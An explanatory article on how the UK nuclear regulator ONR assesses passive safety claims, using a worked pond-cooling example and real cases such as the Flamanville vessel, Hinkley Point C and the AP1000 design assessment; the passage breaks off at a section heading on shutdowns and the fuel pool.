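The exponent of 1.5 is roughly right if the flow of water in the pipes limits the cooling. If the air rising past the rooftop cooler limits it instead, an exponent of about 1.25 would be more realistic. The loop would then remove only 0.91 megawatts with the pond at 80°C, and the pond would settle at about 84°C. Both exponents fit the measurement from the ordinary day perfectly, so that measurement cannot show which is right. A test on the heated copy of the loop could, because it can reach a temperature difference of 45 degrees.

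Where possible, ONR also expects an independent check using a different method. *Design Safety Assurance* explains that a parallel calculation normally gives more assurance than a direct check of the original, because a direct check may only confirm the arithmetic of a mistaken approach. But a parallel calculation does not test the original's intermediate results in detail, so engineers should be careful about using those results elsewhere.

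The analysis should also look for *cliff edges*, where a slightly worse assumption leads to much worse consequences. The water has no cliff edge here, since the wrong exponent makes it about nine degrees hotter, still well short of boiling. The operator would have to check whether the concrete has one just above 80°C.

### Why commissioning tests come too late

The operator has to test the finished loop before relying on it. Under ECM.1, these commissioning tests should show that the plant, as built, does what the safety case claims, and should provide measurements for later comparison. ONR wants as much of the testing as practicable done before radioactive material arrives. For example, the operator could fill the pond with clean water, turn on electric heaters and stop the pumps.

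ONR expects robust processes to remove errors during design, manufacture and construction (paragraph 197). The tests should confirm, as far as practicable, that no errors remain and identify any that do, but they should not be the main way of finding them.

The pond illustrates why this makes sense. If the operator commissions the loop in February, when the air is cold and the cooler works well, a loop that would be inadequate in August could easily pass. The tests can cover only a few combinations of weather, heat and trapped gas, whereas a good design process considers many more. If the loop fails a test because of a basic design mistake, that also casts doubt on its performance in untested conditions, because the earlier checks should have caught the mistake and may have missed others.

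Tests can also miss errors in the specification. ONR warns in its *Safety systems* guide that these errors are common and easily overlooked, especially in complex systems whose behaviour commissioning tests cannot fully cover. If the specification for the loop wrongly gave the hottest day as 25°C, the designers, builders and testers could all follow it exactly and still produce a loop that was too small.

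### Keeping the evidence up to date

A loop that passes its tests may remove less heat as it ages, because deposits can build up in the pipes and dirt on the cooler. If the heat removed fell by 1% a year, the predicted 1.2 megawatts would drop to 1 megawatt after about 18 years, and the pond might operate for 60.

Under ONR's EAD principles, the operator should therefore define a safe working life at the design stage, keep a margin for ageing, and regularly measure anything important that could change. Under the EMT principles, which cover inspection, maintenance and testing, in-service tests should prove the complete system, or the operator should find an equivalent method if a full test is not reasonably practicable. A full test is easier for the valveless loop than for passive systems that operate only in an accident, because the loop is always running.

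ONR prefers to measure the quantity of interest as directly as possible. For flow, the *Safety systems* guide accepts measuring the pressure drop across an orifice plate, a disc with a hole in it, fitted inside the pipe. The plate is a minor obstruction in a pumped circuit, but the loop has only about 610 pascals of driving pressure, so the plate could noticeably reduce the flow being measured. An ultrasonic meter clamped to the outside of the pipe would avoid this problem.

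The periodic review is a chance to check whether the original assumptions still hold. In the draft, ONR specifically mentions the effect of climate change on external hazards. If the review raised the assumed temperature of the hottest day from 35°C to 40°C, the loop would remove about 1.0 megawatt with the pond at 80°C, even using the optimistic exponent. The margin would disappear although the loop itself had not changed. The operator should also check whether the pond now holds hotter fuel than originally assumed.

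### The limit on claims about identical equipment

The evidence so far covers one loop, but the single failure criterion probably requires two. The operator cannot simply multiply the two loops' failure probabilities, because one cause could disable both.

The usual limit of one failure in 100,000 demands comes from EDR.3, the principle on common cause failure (EDS.5 in the draft). ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and analysis methods can support for a simple system. For novel or complex systems, it suggests one in 10,000 or even one in 1,000 may be more suitable, because engineers know less about how such systems fail. An operator with exceptionally good data could argue for a lower figure than one in 100,000.

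The *Safety systems* guide is stricter. Its normal limit for systems without diversity is one failure in 10,000 demands, and it accepts one in 100,000 only in exceptional cases. An operator that claims fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands must also justify not using diversity.

For example, suppose the pumps stop for long enough to need the loops once every ten years. The operator wants this to cause an accident less than once in 10 million years, the frequency below which the *Safety systems* guide no longer calls for a special safety system, provided that the risk is ALARP. If the operator cautiously treats every failure of the backup cooling as an accident, the backup cooling must fail less than once in a million demands.

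The table compares some ways of reaching this target. It assumes that each loop fails once in 10,000 demands and that a standby pump, which shares no causes of failure with the loops, fails once in 100.

| Backup cooling | If all failures were independent | With a limit of 1 in 100,000 for identical loops | With a limit of 1 in 10,000 for identical loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loop | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
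| Two loops | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three loops | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two loops and a pump | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

Under either limit, only the design with the pump reaches the target. The third loop adds nothing to the claim, but a mediocre pump improves it by a factor of 100. The limit therefore gives designers another reason to combine passive and active measures.

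The pump has to differ from the loop in ways that keep one fault from disabling both. ONR's examples of diversity include different manufacturers, design teams, working principles and physical methods. A second loop from another manufacturer might protect the pond against a batch of bad welds, but it would not help if both designers used the wrong exponent. A pump avoids that mistake because it does not depend on natural circulation.

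The operator also has to keep the pump separate from the loops. If they all used the same cooler on the roof, one fire could disable them all. The *Safety systems* guide gives no credit to a safety system if the fault it protects against could also disable it. If a safety system only shares parts with ordinary equipment, inspectors should normally limit the claimed reliability to about one failure in 10 demands.

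The draft drops the numerical limit but keeps the reasoning in EDS.5, which explains that common cause failure, rather than the number of copies, limits the reliability of identical equipment. High reliability claims are credible only with measures such as diversity and segregation (physically separating the equipment). The limits in the *Safety systems* guide remain for now, but ONR plans a major update of that guide. If the update drops them too, operators may find it easier to argue for higher reliability figures, and inspectors will have less to cite when they disagree.

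### Recording how a passive system could fail

Operators summarise their protection in a *fault schedule*, a table that links each fault to its frequency, its possible consequences and the measures that protect against it. Power cuts, worn bearings and blocked filters could all stop the pond's pumps and make the loops necessary, so the operator should add the frequencies of these faults together. Counting them separately, which ONR's guide calls "salami slicing", could make each one look too rare to matter.

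The draft includes passive measures in the fault schedule (DBA.5). Under paragraph 407 of the 2014 edition, operators were already expected to list any passive measures they relied on. Listing them is still useful because people can forget that a piece of pipework is protecting them, and then alter it or build something next to it.

The draft makes a clearer change to probabilistic safety analysis, the calculation of overall risk. The 2014 edition gave a list of things to include, which was not meant to be complete. It covered broken components, common causes, maintenance and human error, but did not name passive failures. An analyst who followed it closely could have included a leak in the loop but left out the possibility that an intact loop removes too little heat. ONR now adds the "failure of passive systems and components" to the list, in PSA.4. The operator chooses the method and has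 to justify it.

A safety measure can also cause trouble when it works as designed. The *Safety systems* guide tells inspectors to check whether the operator has considered this. The valveless loop cannot be turned off in winter, for example, so the water in the roof cooler might freeze and split a pipe.

### When evidence is missing

How much a gap in the evidence matters depends on the stage of the project. According to ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which TAG-001 has since replaced, an early safety case is mostly a statement of intentions, claims and principles, while a case for an operating plant needs much more analysis and evidence. An inspector could reasonably accept an untested exponent in a concept design if the operator had planned a test, but the same gap would be much more serious by the time fuel arrived.

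The operator can deal with a gap by making pessimistic assumptions. In this example, it could use the exponent of 1.25 and fit a larger cooler. A cooler a little over 10% larger would just keep the pond below 80°C, and any safety margin would require a still larger one.

Pessimistic assumptions can also accumulate. If an analyst reduced the predicted cooling by 10% for each of five separate uncertainties, the total reduction would be 41%, and the operator would need a loop with about 70% more capacity. In the draft, ONR suggests checking whether the combined caution is still appropriate.

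The operator can also do more work, such as the heated test. ONR expects operators to reduce any uncertainty large enough to undermine confidence in the risk analysis. If the data are still inadequate, the operator should make sure it will notice the start of a failure and that the consequences will be small. This might mean inspecting the loop more often or replacing parts after a fixed time.

Otherwise, the operator can claim less, such as one failure in 100 demands for the loop, and rely on other measures for the rest of the protection. Inspectors should be wary if the operator instead keeps refining the calculation until the result just meets a target. ONR says a small revision of this kind "does not make an unsafe situation safe", and tells inspectors to take a pessimistic view of results that only just pass.

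It can be hard to decide how much evidence is enough, according to industry representatives who helped to develop *Ways of Working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, the nine joint principles on ALARP and its environmental counterpart, BAT. The uncertainty sometimes leads to excessive caution or unnecessary work, and in some cases the caution has increased another risk.

The most sensible answer for the loop might be to raise the temperature limit in the claim from 80°C to 90°C, if the operator can show that the concrete tolerates it. On a 35°C day, the loop would then remove about 1.17 megawatts at the limit, even with the pessimistic exponent. The operator would still have to demonstrate that the loop works, but the claim would no longer depend on which exponent is right.

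## Claims that a failure is impossible or can be discounted

If both of the pond's loops fail, the standby pump can still cool the fuel. Many power reactors hold their fuel and hot, pressurised cooling water in a thick steel container called a reactor pressure vessel, which has no such backup. If the vessel burst, the water would pour out, and designers have no practical way to guarantee that the fuel would still be cooled. The operator therefore has to argue that the vessel will not burst.

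An operator could make any of three claims about a failure this serious:

- It is physically impossible, which is the standard for inherent safety. For example, spent fuel that has cooled for many years may give off too little heat to boil its pond, even with every pump stopped, as long as nobody adds hotter fuel.
- It is extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence. The operator needs a very low estimate of its frequency and strong reasons to trust that estimate.
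- The component is so reliable that designers can leave its failure out of the design basis, the set of faults that the plant must withstand. ONR calls this a highest reliability claim. The component could still fail, but the plant would have no protection designed for that failure.

Confidence in an estimate can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose an analysis predicts that a vessel will burst once in 10 million years, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is once in 10,000 years. The average over both possibilities is about once in 900,000 years, eleven times as often as predicted. About 90% of that risk comes from the possible mistake, so refining the calculation until it predicts once in 100 million years would hardly help. The operator would do better to look for evidence that could expose the mistake.

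### Practical elimination

Principle KP.3 of the 2026 draft covers the first two claims. ONR expects operators to show, under this principle, that they have "practically eliminated" any accident sequence that could lead to a large or early release of radioactivity. A release is large if people off the site would need protection that is not limited in time or area, and early if it happens before measures such as evacuation can take effect.

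A sequence can count as "practically eliminated" even if it is still possible. The safety case has to show either that the sequence is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that the plant's safety measures make it extremely unlikely. In the second case, evidence of an extremely low frequency is not enough on its own. ONR also expects suitable measures at the first four levels of defence in depth, which cover everything short of the off-site emergency response, and two kinds of analysis, one that estimates probabilities and one that tests the design against fixed conditions. ONR accepts that this full demonstration may be disproportionate for some facilities.

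This principle is hard to apply to a burst vessel. A burst is physically possible, so the operator has to use the second route, but little could control the accident once the vessel had burst. Neither KP.3 nor the draft's principle on highest reliability explains how to reconcile the two principles. The most sensible reading may be that the measures have to act before the burst, for example by relieving excess pressure or detecting a leak.

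### Leaving a failure out of the design basis

Principle ECS.5 of the draft covers highest reliability claims. ONR calls this a "demanding" approach and says that, where possible, safety should rely on more balanced defence in depth. Operators typically make these claims only for robust passive structures, especially the parts of a reactor that hold its cooling water under pressure.

In the 2014 edition, ONR called the approach "onerous" and covered it in its principles on metal components, EMC.1 to EMC.34. The first three apply to the highest reliability components. Under EMC.1, a component should be as free of defects as possible and should also tolerate defects, because no manufacturer can prove that a large piece of steel contains no cracks. EMC.2 calls for a thorough examination of the relevant science and of earlier cases, and EMC.3 for evidence that covers the most demanding situations.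 ONR lists 16 kinds of evidence, including proven materials, tests of the steel, inspections before and during service, and a process for learning from other plants.

The draft merges these three principles into a new EMC.1 and cuts the number of EMC principles to seven, partly by moving some content into general principles on materials and defects. It keeps the central expectations but drops the list of 16. Inspectors can still find the list in ONR's *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024), a guide to applying the 2014 principles.

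In that guide, ONR says it "does not seek or encourage" highest reliability claims, though it will assess them on their merits. An operator cannot simply assert that a component is robust, or make the claim to avoid analysing a failure. The claim is appropriate only if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable or the operator cannot show that they would be acceptable. For example, according to ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), the licensee of Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, sorts mechanical components into three types. It designs the plant to withstand the failure of the first type. For the second, it shows that the consequences may be tolerable under somewhat less cautious assumptions. Only the third type, which includes the reactor vessel, needs a highest reliability claim.

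Under the 2014 principles, if the evidence falls short and the operator can't improve it, the operator has to go back and consider what would happen if the component failed. The operator cannot use ALARP to argue that the missing evidence would cost too much, because ALARP applies only to improvements beyond the minimum that makes the claim plausible.

### Why operating experience is not enough

*The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases* sets out the conclusions of TAGSI, a British technical advisory group on the structural integrity of nuclear plant. It calls a vessel failure "incredible" if it would happen less than once in 10 million years. Experience with conventional pressure vessels had shown a rate of about once in 100,000 years, so a nuclear operator has to claim a rate 100 times lower.

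Engineers would need about 30 million years of vessel operation without a failure to support the lower figure with 95% confidence by statistics alone. ONR reports that the world's water-cooled reactors had accumulated about 15,000 years of operation by the end of 2015. Even if no vessel had failed in that time, engineers could conclude only that failures are rarer than about once in 5,000 years of operation, and the data would combine vessels of different designs and ages.

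ONR therefore treats the claim as an engineering judgement. The 2014 edition includes a rule of thumb that it is not plausible to claim a pressure vessel will fail much less often than once in 10 million to 100 million years. For a single pipe weld, the limit on a plausible claim is once in 100 million to a billion years. A plant could have many such welds, and if 1,000 of them each failed once in 100 million years, one would fail every 100,000 years on average, so ONR says that a safety case should not discount failures for large numbers of welds. The draft's EMC principles omit these figures.

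Even the best plausible claim may leave a considerable risk. For accidents that could eventually kill 100 or more people, the boundary of unacceptable risk is once in 100,000 years, and inspectors stop pressing for improvements when the frequency is down to once in 10 million years. But ONR warns that a burst vessel could release up to about 100 times as much radioactivity as these levels imply, in which case both levels should be 100 times lower. A vessel expected to burst once in 10 million years would then be at the boundary of unacceptable risk. To reach the level where inspectors stop pressing, the operator would have to claim once in a billion years, which ONR would not believe.

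### Five lines of argument for one vessel

The British approach to this problem developed around Sizewell B, the country's first civil pressurised water reactor. Its safety case had two parts, according to ONR. The first, "achievement of integrity", showed that the makers had followed an established code and taken extra precautions. The second, "demonstration of integrity", showed that the finished vessel could tolerate defects, with inspections to support the analysis.

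TAGSI later favoured a "multi-legged" case, in which each leg is a conceptually different argument. *Developments in Structural Integrity Safety Cases for Highest Reliability Components* calls the idea "conceptual defence-in-depth". Because a plant cannot have several vessels around the same fuel, the operator gives several reasons to believe that the one vessel will hold. The evidence that ONR expects falls roughly into five lines of argument.

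The operator starts with sound design and manufacture. ONR treats compliance with a design code as the minimum and expects further measures, such as tighter control of the steel's composition and independent oversight of the factory. Designers should also reduce the number and length of welds, where serious defects are more common. Using larger forgings (pieces of steel shaped under great pressure) reduces welding, but it is harder to give a very large forging the same properties throughout.

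Testing can show whether the vessel was made as the manufacturer intended. Laboratories break samples of the steel and its welds to measure their *toughness*, or resistance to crack growth. The manufacturer also pressurises the completed vessel. This is a good check of the material's strength and the walls' thickness, but ONR says operators should not rely on it as a significant argument that there are no cracks. A vessel with a crack might pass the test and the crack might grow later, and the test itself could extend the crack slightly.

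Fracture analysis estimates how large a crack the vessel could tolerate. In the simplest theory, the critical depth depends on toughness and stress:

critical crack depth ∝ (toughness ÷ stress)²

ONR compares the crack that the vessel could tolerate at the end of its life with the crack that inspectors can reliably find:

defect size margin = tolerable crack size ÷ reliably detectable crack size

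For the highest-reliability components, the target is a margin of at least two, after accounting for cracks growing and steel becoming more brittle. This target comes from studies of reactor vessels for the Sizewell B inquiry.

Inspection provides the denominator of that ratio. For the most important components, ONR expects several methods, such as ultrasound and X-rays, and repeat examinations by different teams where appropriate. Inspectors usually have to pass blind trials, where they do not know which defects the test pieces contain. A qualification body assesses both the procedure and the inspectors, and ONR prefers that body to be an independent third party.

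The last line of argument is that there would be warning of a failure. Operators inspect the vessel during its life, test samples of similar steel for embrittlement by radiation, and watch for leaks. A leak can give useful warning if a crack grows through the wall and then stays stable. But ONR does not accept warning from leaks as the main argument for a highest reliability component, and inspectors may give it little weight where the wall is thick. Steel is more likely to give warning when it is warm enough to be ductile, meaning that it stretches before it breaks. ONR therefore expects reactor vessels to be ductile during normal operation.

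ONR looks for enough strength across the lines that a shortcoming in one could not by itself cause the vessel to burst. Inspectors should consider each line separately, then look for anything that could weaken several at once.

### What brittle steel would do to the argument

In an invented example, inspectors can reliably find a crack 10 mm deep, and the vessel could tolerate one 25 mm deep at the end of its life. The margin is 2.5, which is above the target. If the steel is 30% less tough than assumed, the tolerable depth falls to about 12 mm and the margin to 1.2. If it is 40% less tough, the tolerable depth is 9 mm, so inspectors could miss a crack large enough to break the vessel.

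One mistake about the steel would therefore weaken most of the case. The manufacturer would have failed to produce the intended material, and the fracture analysis would use the wrong toughness. The inspectors could do their work perfectly and still miss dangerous cracks, because they would be looking for larger ones. Warning would also be less likely, because a crack in brittle steel can spread suddenly. The pressure test would still be a separate check, but it is weak evidence about cracks. Tests of the steel could reveal the mistake, but only if the samples came from the brittle part of the vessel or from a part with the same properties.

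### The Flamanville 3 vessel

Something similar happened at Flamanville 3, a French reactor of the same EPR type as those at Hinkley Point C. French rules require manufacturers to show that a component has the required properties throughout its volume. In 2011, the French nuclear regulator, ASN, asked for evidence that the Flamanville equipment met these rules. In 2012, the manufacturer, Areva, proposed cutting up and testing a vessel head made in the same way as the top and bottom domes of the Flamanville vessel.

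The results came in 2014. ONR reports that the steel near the centre of the forging's outer surface contained about 0.30% carbon, above the specified maximum of 0.22%. Too much carbon can make steel less tough. In a Charpy test, which measures the energy needed to break a notched bar, samples from the central region absorbed an average of 52 joules, while the design code required 80. The lowest result was 36 joules, against a minimum of 60 for any single test. Measurements on the actual domes then showed a similar distribution of carbon.

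The type of steel was well established, but the manufacturer cast the domes from 156-tonne ingots, larger than those for earlier reactors, and used a different casting method. Carbon and impurities collect in the part of a large ingot that solidifies last. The manufacturer should have removed this part but left some of it in the domes. An operator could truthfully have said that the material was proven, but that claim would have relied on experience with smaller ingots and a different process.

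According to World Nuclear News' *ASN allows longer use of Flamanville EPR vessel head*, Areva disclosed the problem in April 2015 and began a test programme to show that the steel was strong enough even in an accident. In October 2018, ASN authorised the vessel on condition that the operator, EDF, monitored how the carbon-rich steel aged and carried out special inspections. ASN limited the use of the existing top head to the end of 2024 because nobody could yet confirm that those inspections were feasible there. After construction delays postponed the reactor's start, ASN (2023) allowed the head to stay until the first refuelling outage.

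The manufacturing evidence had proved weaker than assumed, and the operator had to make up for it with more testing, analysis and inspection, though the regulator did not conclude that the vessel was likely to burst. The operator could not show that inspection would work for the top head, so the head could stay only for a limited time. This supports using several lines of argument. It also shows how much can depend on asking for a test of the right piece of steel, since ultrasonic inspection detects cracks and would not measure the carbon.

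### When inspection misses the defect

Other lines of argument have failed too. In 2012, inspectors found thousands of small cracks in the vessel of Doel 3, a Belgian reactor commissioned in the early 1980s, and then similar cracks at its sister plant, Tihange 2. Hydrogen trapped in the steel had caused them during manufacture. ONR notes that the factory inspectors could have detected these cracks and should have reported them, but nobody has explained why they did not. The Belgian regulator eventually judged the cracks tolerable and let both reactors restart.

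At Sizewell A, an older British plant, a 1996 inspection programme revealed cracks up to 25 mm deep and 4.4 metres long in boiler walls 57 mm thick. The cracks had formed during heat treatment in the early 1960s, and the operator ran the plant for about 30 years without knowing they were there. The makers had used an unusual steel that needed particular care when welded. The boilers had presumably passed their pressure tests with these cracks already present, which supports ONR's caution about such tests.

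These cases show that a good manufacturer, an established material and a completed inspection can each give false reassurance. They do not show that highest reliability claims are usually wrong, because none of the defects caused a vessel to burst. ONR also chose the cases to illustrate problems, so they are a poor guide to how often problems occur.

The more a safety case rests on one design property, the more evidence that property needs. For a reactor vessel, the critical property is toughness, because the fracture analysis, the inspection target and the chance of a warning all depend on it. A pipe made of the same steel may need much less evidence if the plant can safely withstand its failure. ONR similarly states in its 2014 principles that the strength and extent of the evidence should match its importance to the whole safety case.

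### What ONR asked of Hinkley Point C

Years before the Flamanville results became public, Hinkley Point C's licensee, NNB GenCo, promised ONR evidence of the chemical composition of the vessel's forgings, toughness tests on them, and qualified inspections. ONR reports that most of these commitments predate the site licence of 2012.

ONR tightened its control for a related reason. In 2016, investigators identified falsified records at the Le Creusot forge in France, which was due to supply important parts for Hinkley Point C. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ONR then carried out an inspection whose findings it rated amber, with weaknesses in areas such as quality assurance and learning lessons. In early 2018, after NNB GenCo identified shortfalls at the forge, ONR decided to require its formal agreement before the first major reactor component could come to the site.

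That component was supposed to be the reactor vessel, but the schedule changed and a pump casing made by another company in Italy came first. ONR's *Hinkley Point C Construction* (2022) acknowledges that the check would therefore not fully serve its purpose of examining the licensee's oversight of welded components from the factories of Framatome, Areva's successor. By then, ONR had carried out 28 interventions on structural integrity at the project and raised 13 formal issues, all but one of which had been resolved. ONR agreed to delivery of the casing but planned closer oversight of later parts from Framatome.

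Installation of the vessel itself could not begin without ONR's consent. ONR wanted confidence that earlier quality problems at Framatome's factory had not affected the safety case. It also considered the progress of independent tests and whether irregularities in manufacturing records at Japan Steel Works, which makes forgings for nuclear use, threatened the vessel. Installing a vessel would not normally have needed formal permission, since the immediate risks are mostly those of moving a 500-tonne object. ONR required it partly to put the basis for its confidence in the vessel on the public record.

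NNB GenCo had listed 20 open points when the vessel left the factory in 2022. Six were still open when ONR assessed the request for installation, and ONR accepted this because the remaining work would mostly provide further confirmation. NNB GenCo has to finish that work before hot functional testing, a stage of commissioning. *Second Reactor Pressure Vessel Arrives At Hinkley Point C From France* (Dalton, 2026) reported that the vessel was welded in place by January 2026. A bad result from the remaining work would now be much harder to act on than it would have been in the factory.

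## How inspectors treated passive safety claims in real assessments

Generic Design Assessment (GDA) exists so that ONR can find weaknesses in a reactor design before it is built. ONR and the Environment Agency use it to assess a design before they make decisions about a particular site. According to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 design completes UK regulatory assessment*, GDA is voluntary for reactor designers and is policy rather than law, but the government expects every new nuclear project to go through it.

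The AP1000, a pressurised water reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse, is a good test of how inspectors treat passive claims because gravity, compressed gas and natural circulation drive its main safety systems. ONR examined Westinghouse's claims in Step 2 of the assessment, the arguments in Step 3 and the evidence in Step 4, according to its *Step 4 Fault Studies* (2011).

The evidence fell short in many areas. In December 2011, ONR gave the design an interim acceptance with 51 "GDA issues" that Westinghouse had to resolve before ONR could consider a full acceptance (ONR, 2017). Westinghouse paused the process, returned in 2014 and finished in March 2017. Those last three years took almost 6,000 days of ONR staff time and cost Westinghouse about £11.5 million, according to ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017).

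### How the AP1000 cools itself

Suppose the AP1000 loses its normal cooling and shuts down, but no water has leaked from the reactor circuit. Valves open, and hot water rises from the reactor into tubes inside a large tank above the core. The water cools in the tubes and sinks back to the reactor.

The water in the tank eventually boils. The steam condenses on the inside of the containment, the steel vessel that encloses the reactor, and runs down the wall as a thin film of water into a gutter, which returns it to the tank. Outside, water from another tank flows down the steel under gravity while air rises past it, carrying the heat into the atmosphere.

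If the reactor circuit leaks, other tanks replace the lost water. Two drain by gravity while the reactor is at full pressure, and others use compressed nitrogen. Valves then lower the reactor's pressure in four stages until the large tank can also drain into the reactor.

Westinghouse claimed that the AP1000's passive systems could deal with every fault in the design basis for 72 hours without any action by an operator. These systems need no pumps, fans or diesel generators, but they do need valves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* notes that some of these valves are powered by batteries or compressed air. Much of the AP1000's protection is therefore "actively initiated", in the terms of ONR's 2026 draft.

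ONR accepted much of this by 2011. Westinghouse had used experimental rigs to study how the new systems behaved and check its computer models, and ONR hired German analysts to test some of the results with their own models. Most of the remaining issues concerned particular steps in the sequence.

### Water that might not return to the tank

Westinghouse originally claimed that the tubes in the tank could cool the reactor indefinitely, provided the circuit did not leak. That depended on nearly all the steam returning to the tank as water. Some would inevitably condense on equipment or drip to the bottom of the building, and if the water level in the tank fell far enough, the tubes would be exposed.

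In the formal issue, ONR asked for evidence that 95% of the water would return. A small error in this figure matters a lot:

time until the tank runs low ∝ 1 ÷ (1 − fraction of water returned)

If 90% returns instead of 95%, the tank loses water twice as fast. If only 80% returns, it loses water four times as fast.

ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017) shows that the claim had little support. Westinghouse's original analyses assumed a constant 90%, and the longest covered about nine hours, although the claim was for at least 72. Designers usually concentrate on the first seconds or minutes of such faults, when the fuel is closest to its limits, so nobody had analysed the water's behaviour for long enough.

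Westinghouse then built test rigs, with American and Chinese regulators also pressing for an answer. One obstacle was a girder that runs around the inside of the containment and supports a crane. It consists of 80 welded boxes with small openings at their corners. The designers had expected water to flow through these openings to the gutter, but not enough did.

Westinghouse decided to block the openings and add pipes to carry the water down to the gutter. A later design review found that the new pipes would miss water condensing inside the boxes, so Westinghouse sealed the bottoms of the boxes and added four more pipes. It also extended a lip above the gutter to catch more of the flow.

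ONR's contractor, Amec Foster Wheeler, still had doubts because the first tests had used unrealistic temperatures and because slightly misaligned plates in the dome might make more water fall off than Westinghouse assumed. Westinghouse answered with a second set of tests, at realistic temperatures and pressures and with the worst permitted misalignment, which supported its original assumptions. Westinghouse had not formally included these tests in its submissions to other regulators, but the ONR inspector considered them important for closing the issue.

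Westinghouse's final claims were more modest. Using cautious assumptions, it showed that the passive systems could keep the reactor in a stable, safe state for at least 72 hours. It no longer claimed that they could do so "indefinitely". Under these assumptions, the tubes would lose effectiveness after about a week, and the plant would then have to release its pressure and let water flow straight into the reactor. With realistic assumptions, the systems could keep the reactor stable and safe for more than 14 days, and the tubes would take over 28 days to be fully uncovered.

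Westinghouse also changed its definition of a safe state. The original definition required a reactor temperature below 215.6°C, but even with the new pipes, the cautious analysis could not show that the reactor would reach this temperature and stay below it for 72 hours. ONR accepted a new definition based on other limits, such as the pressure in the reactor and the margin before the fuel overheats. This was reasonable if those limits are the ones that protect the fuel, but part of the gap between the claim and the evidence closed only because Westinghouse changed the claim.

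The pipes and gutters were also an easy case for the ALARP test. They would add little to the cost of a British plant that nobody had started building. In China, Westinghouse changed the affected parts even though builders had already installed them.

### Valves that must open once

Some of the AP1000's passive cooling depends on 12 squib valves, which use an explosive charge to open. An electric current heats a wire and sets off the charge. Gas from the charge drives a piston down onto a metal cap, which shears off and lets water or steam through. Four of the valves release pressure from the reactor, four let the large tank drain into the reactor, and four let water from the bottom of the containment flow back to the core.

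Squib valves were new to the British nuclear industry. In 2011, ONR was not satisfied with the arguments for choosing them or the evidence that they would work, and it set Westinghouse seven actions. Another 2017 ONR report with the main title *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* covers the resulting work.

The inspector first asked why Westinghouse had chosen explosives. Westinghouse had considered eight kinds of valve and compared three in more detail: one with an electric motor, one driven by compressed air and the squib valve. It looked at reliability, cost, the risk of developing something new and how operators would test each one. ONR accepted this comparison.

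The valves' quality was harder to judge because Britain had no nuclear standard for explosive components. Westinghouse used American military and aerospace standards, which fits ONR's advice to adapt a code from similar equipment when no suitable one exists. The inspector then traced the evidence for three critical parts of the smaller valves: the explosive actuator, the bolt that holds the piston up and the cap that the piston shears off.

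Westinghouse claimed that a valve would fail to open about once in 1,700 demands. To support this with 95% confidence from tests alone, Westinghouse would need roughly 5,200 successful firings under representative conditions, and each firing uses up a charge and a cap. The claim therefore has to rest partly on component tests, manufacturing controls and engineering judgement.

The four injection valves share a design, and a bad batch of explosive could affect them all. ONR's usual limit on claims about identical equipment would therefore apply to the four as a group.

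ONR closed the issue in 2017 but left six "assessment findings", its term for matters that a future licensee must resolve. The licensee would have to test the actuators as built, monitor the heat and other conditions around them, and look for signs of ageing in the part that sets off the charge. It would also have to provide evidence for the reliability of the explosive components. ONR had accepted the choice of valve and its design process before all the evidence for the failure rate was available.

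### Valves that open at the wrong time

A squib valve can also do harm by opening when it isn't needed. The AP1000's main protection system could malfunction and open the valves, releasing the reactor's pressure, a problem ONR considered unique to the AP1000 among pressurised water reactors. Westinghouse's original analysis assumed that the same system would then deal with the consequences. ONR objected that the system might not be available to do so if its own malfunction had caused the accident.

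Another mistaken signal could open the valves at the bottom of the containment. The large tank would then drain onto the floor, disabling both the cooling tubes and the gravity supply to the reactor. The plant would depend on an active system that feeds water to the steam generators, unless the same malfunction had shut that down too.

Westinghouse proposed a hard-wired "blocker" to stop a faulty signal from reaching the pressure-release valves. The company aimed to make unwanted opening of the valves avoidable, or at least rarer than once in 10 million years. In 2017, ONR judged the safety case for the blocker adequate and agreed that the events it guards against were now outside the design basis.

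A blocker is a compromise, because it might also stop a valve from opening in a real accident. If it did so once in 10,000 demands, it would add about 17% to the valve's claimed failure rate, and if it did so once in 1,000, it would almost triple that rate. Both blocker figures are invented for illustration. The design therefore had to protect against unwanted opening without undermining the passive cooling, and the passive system then depended on one more piece of control equipment.

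### Why frequent faults needed a different backup

ONR's demand for backup came largely from arithmetic. British practice is to design against any sequence of failures expected more than about once in 10 million years. As ONR normally credits a safety system with no better than one failure in 100,000 demands, the limit for relying on a single system is:

1 fault in 100 years × 1 failure in 100,000 demands = 1 accident in 10 million years

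A fault that happens more often than once a century therefore needs a second, different means of protection. In practice, ONR asked for this second means when a fault was expected more often than once in 1,000 years.

Westinghouse drew up a table of frequent faults and named a main and a backup measure for each safety function. Where it could choose, it preferred a passive backup to an active one. But it sometimes listed the same feature, or part of it, as both the main and the backup measure. In those cases, the inspector thought ONR should treat a further system, typically an active one, as the real backup.

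American practice had classed most of the AP1000's active systems as "non-safety". For the UK, Westinghouse upgraded several of them to Class 2, including the standby diesel generators, the pumps that cool the reactor during a normal shutdown and a second control system that can start safety equipment if the main one fails. The passive systems remained the first line of protection, but the British safety case formally relied on pumps and generators that the original analysis had mostly left out.

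ONR also disagreed with Westinghouse about when to count failures of passive parts. Westinghouse considered them only from 24 hours after a fault began, while British practice is to count them from the start. Westinghouse's review found several places where a single failure could matter. For example, the reactor has only one bundle of cooling tubes, and the failure of a normally open valve at the inlet could disable the bundle. ONR concluded that the design could generally tolerate such failures because other systems could still deliver the safety function.

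Some questions about backup remained in 2011, mainly for faults that change the rate of the chain reaction. ONR expected that Westinghouse might have to improve the neutron detectors inside the core. A third report in the 2017 series, ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017), records that the inspector agreed better detectors were not reasonably practicable. After a lot of new analysis, Westinghouse identified one further change. The second control system would automatically add borated water and stop unborated water from diluting it during certain shutdown conditions, because too little boron could restart the chain reaction.

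### Shutdowns and the fuel pool

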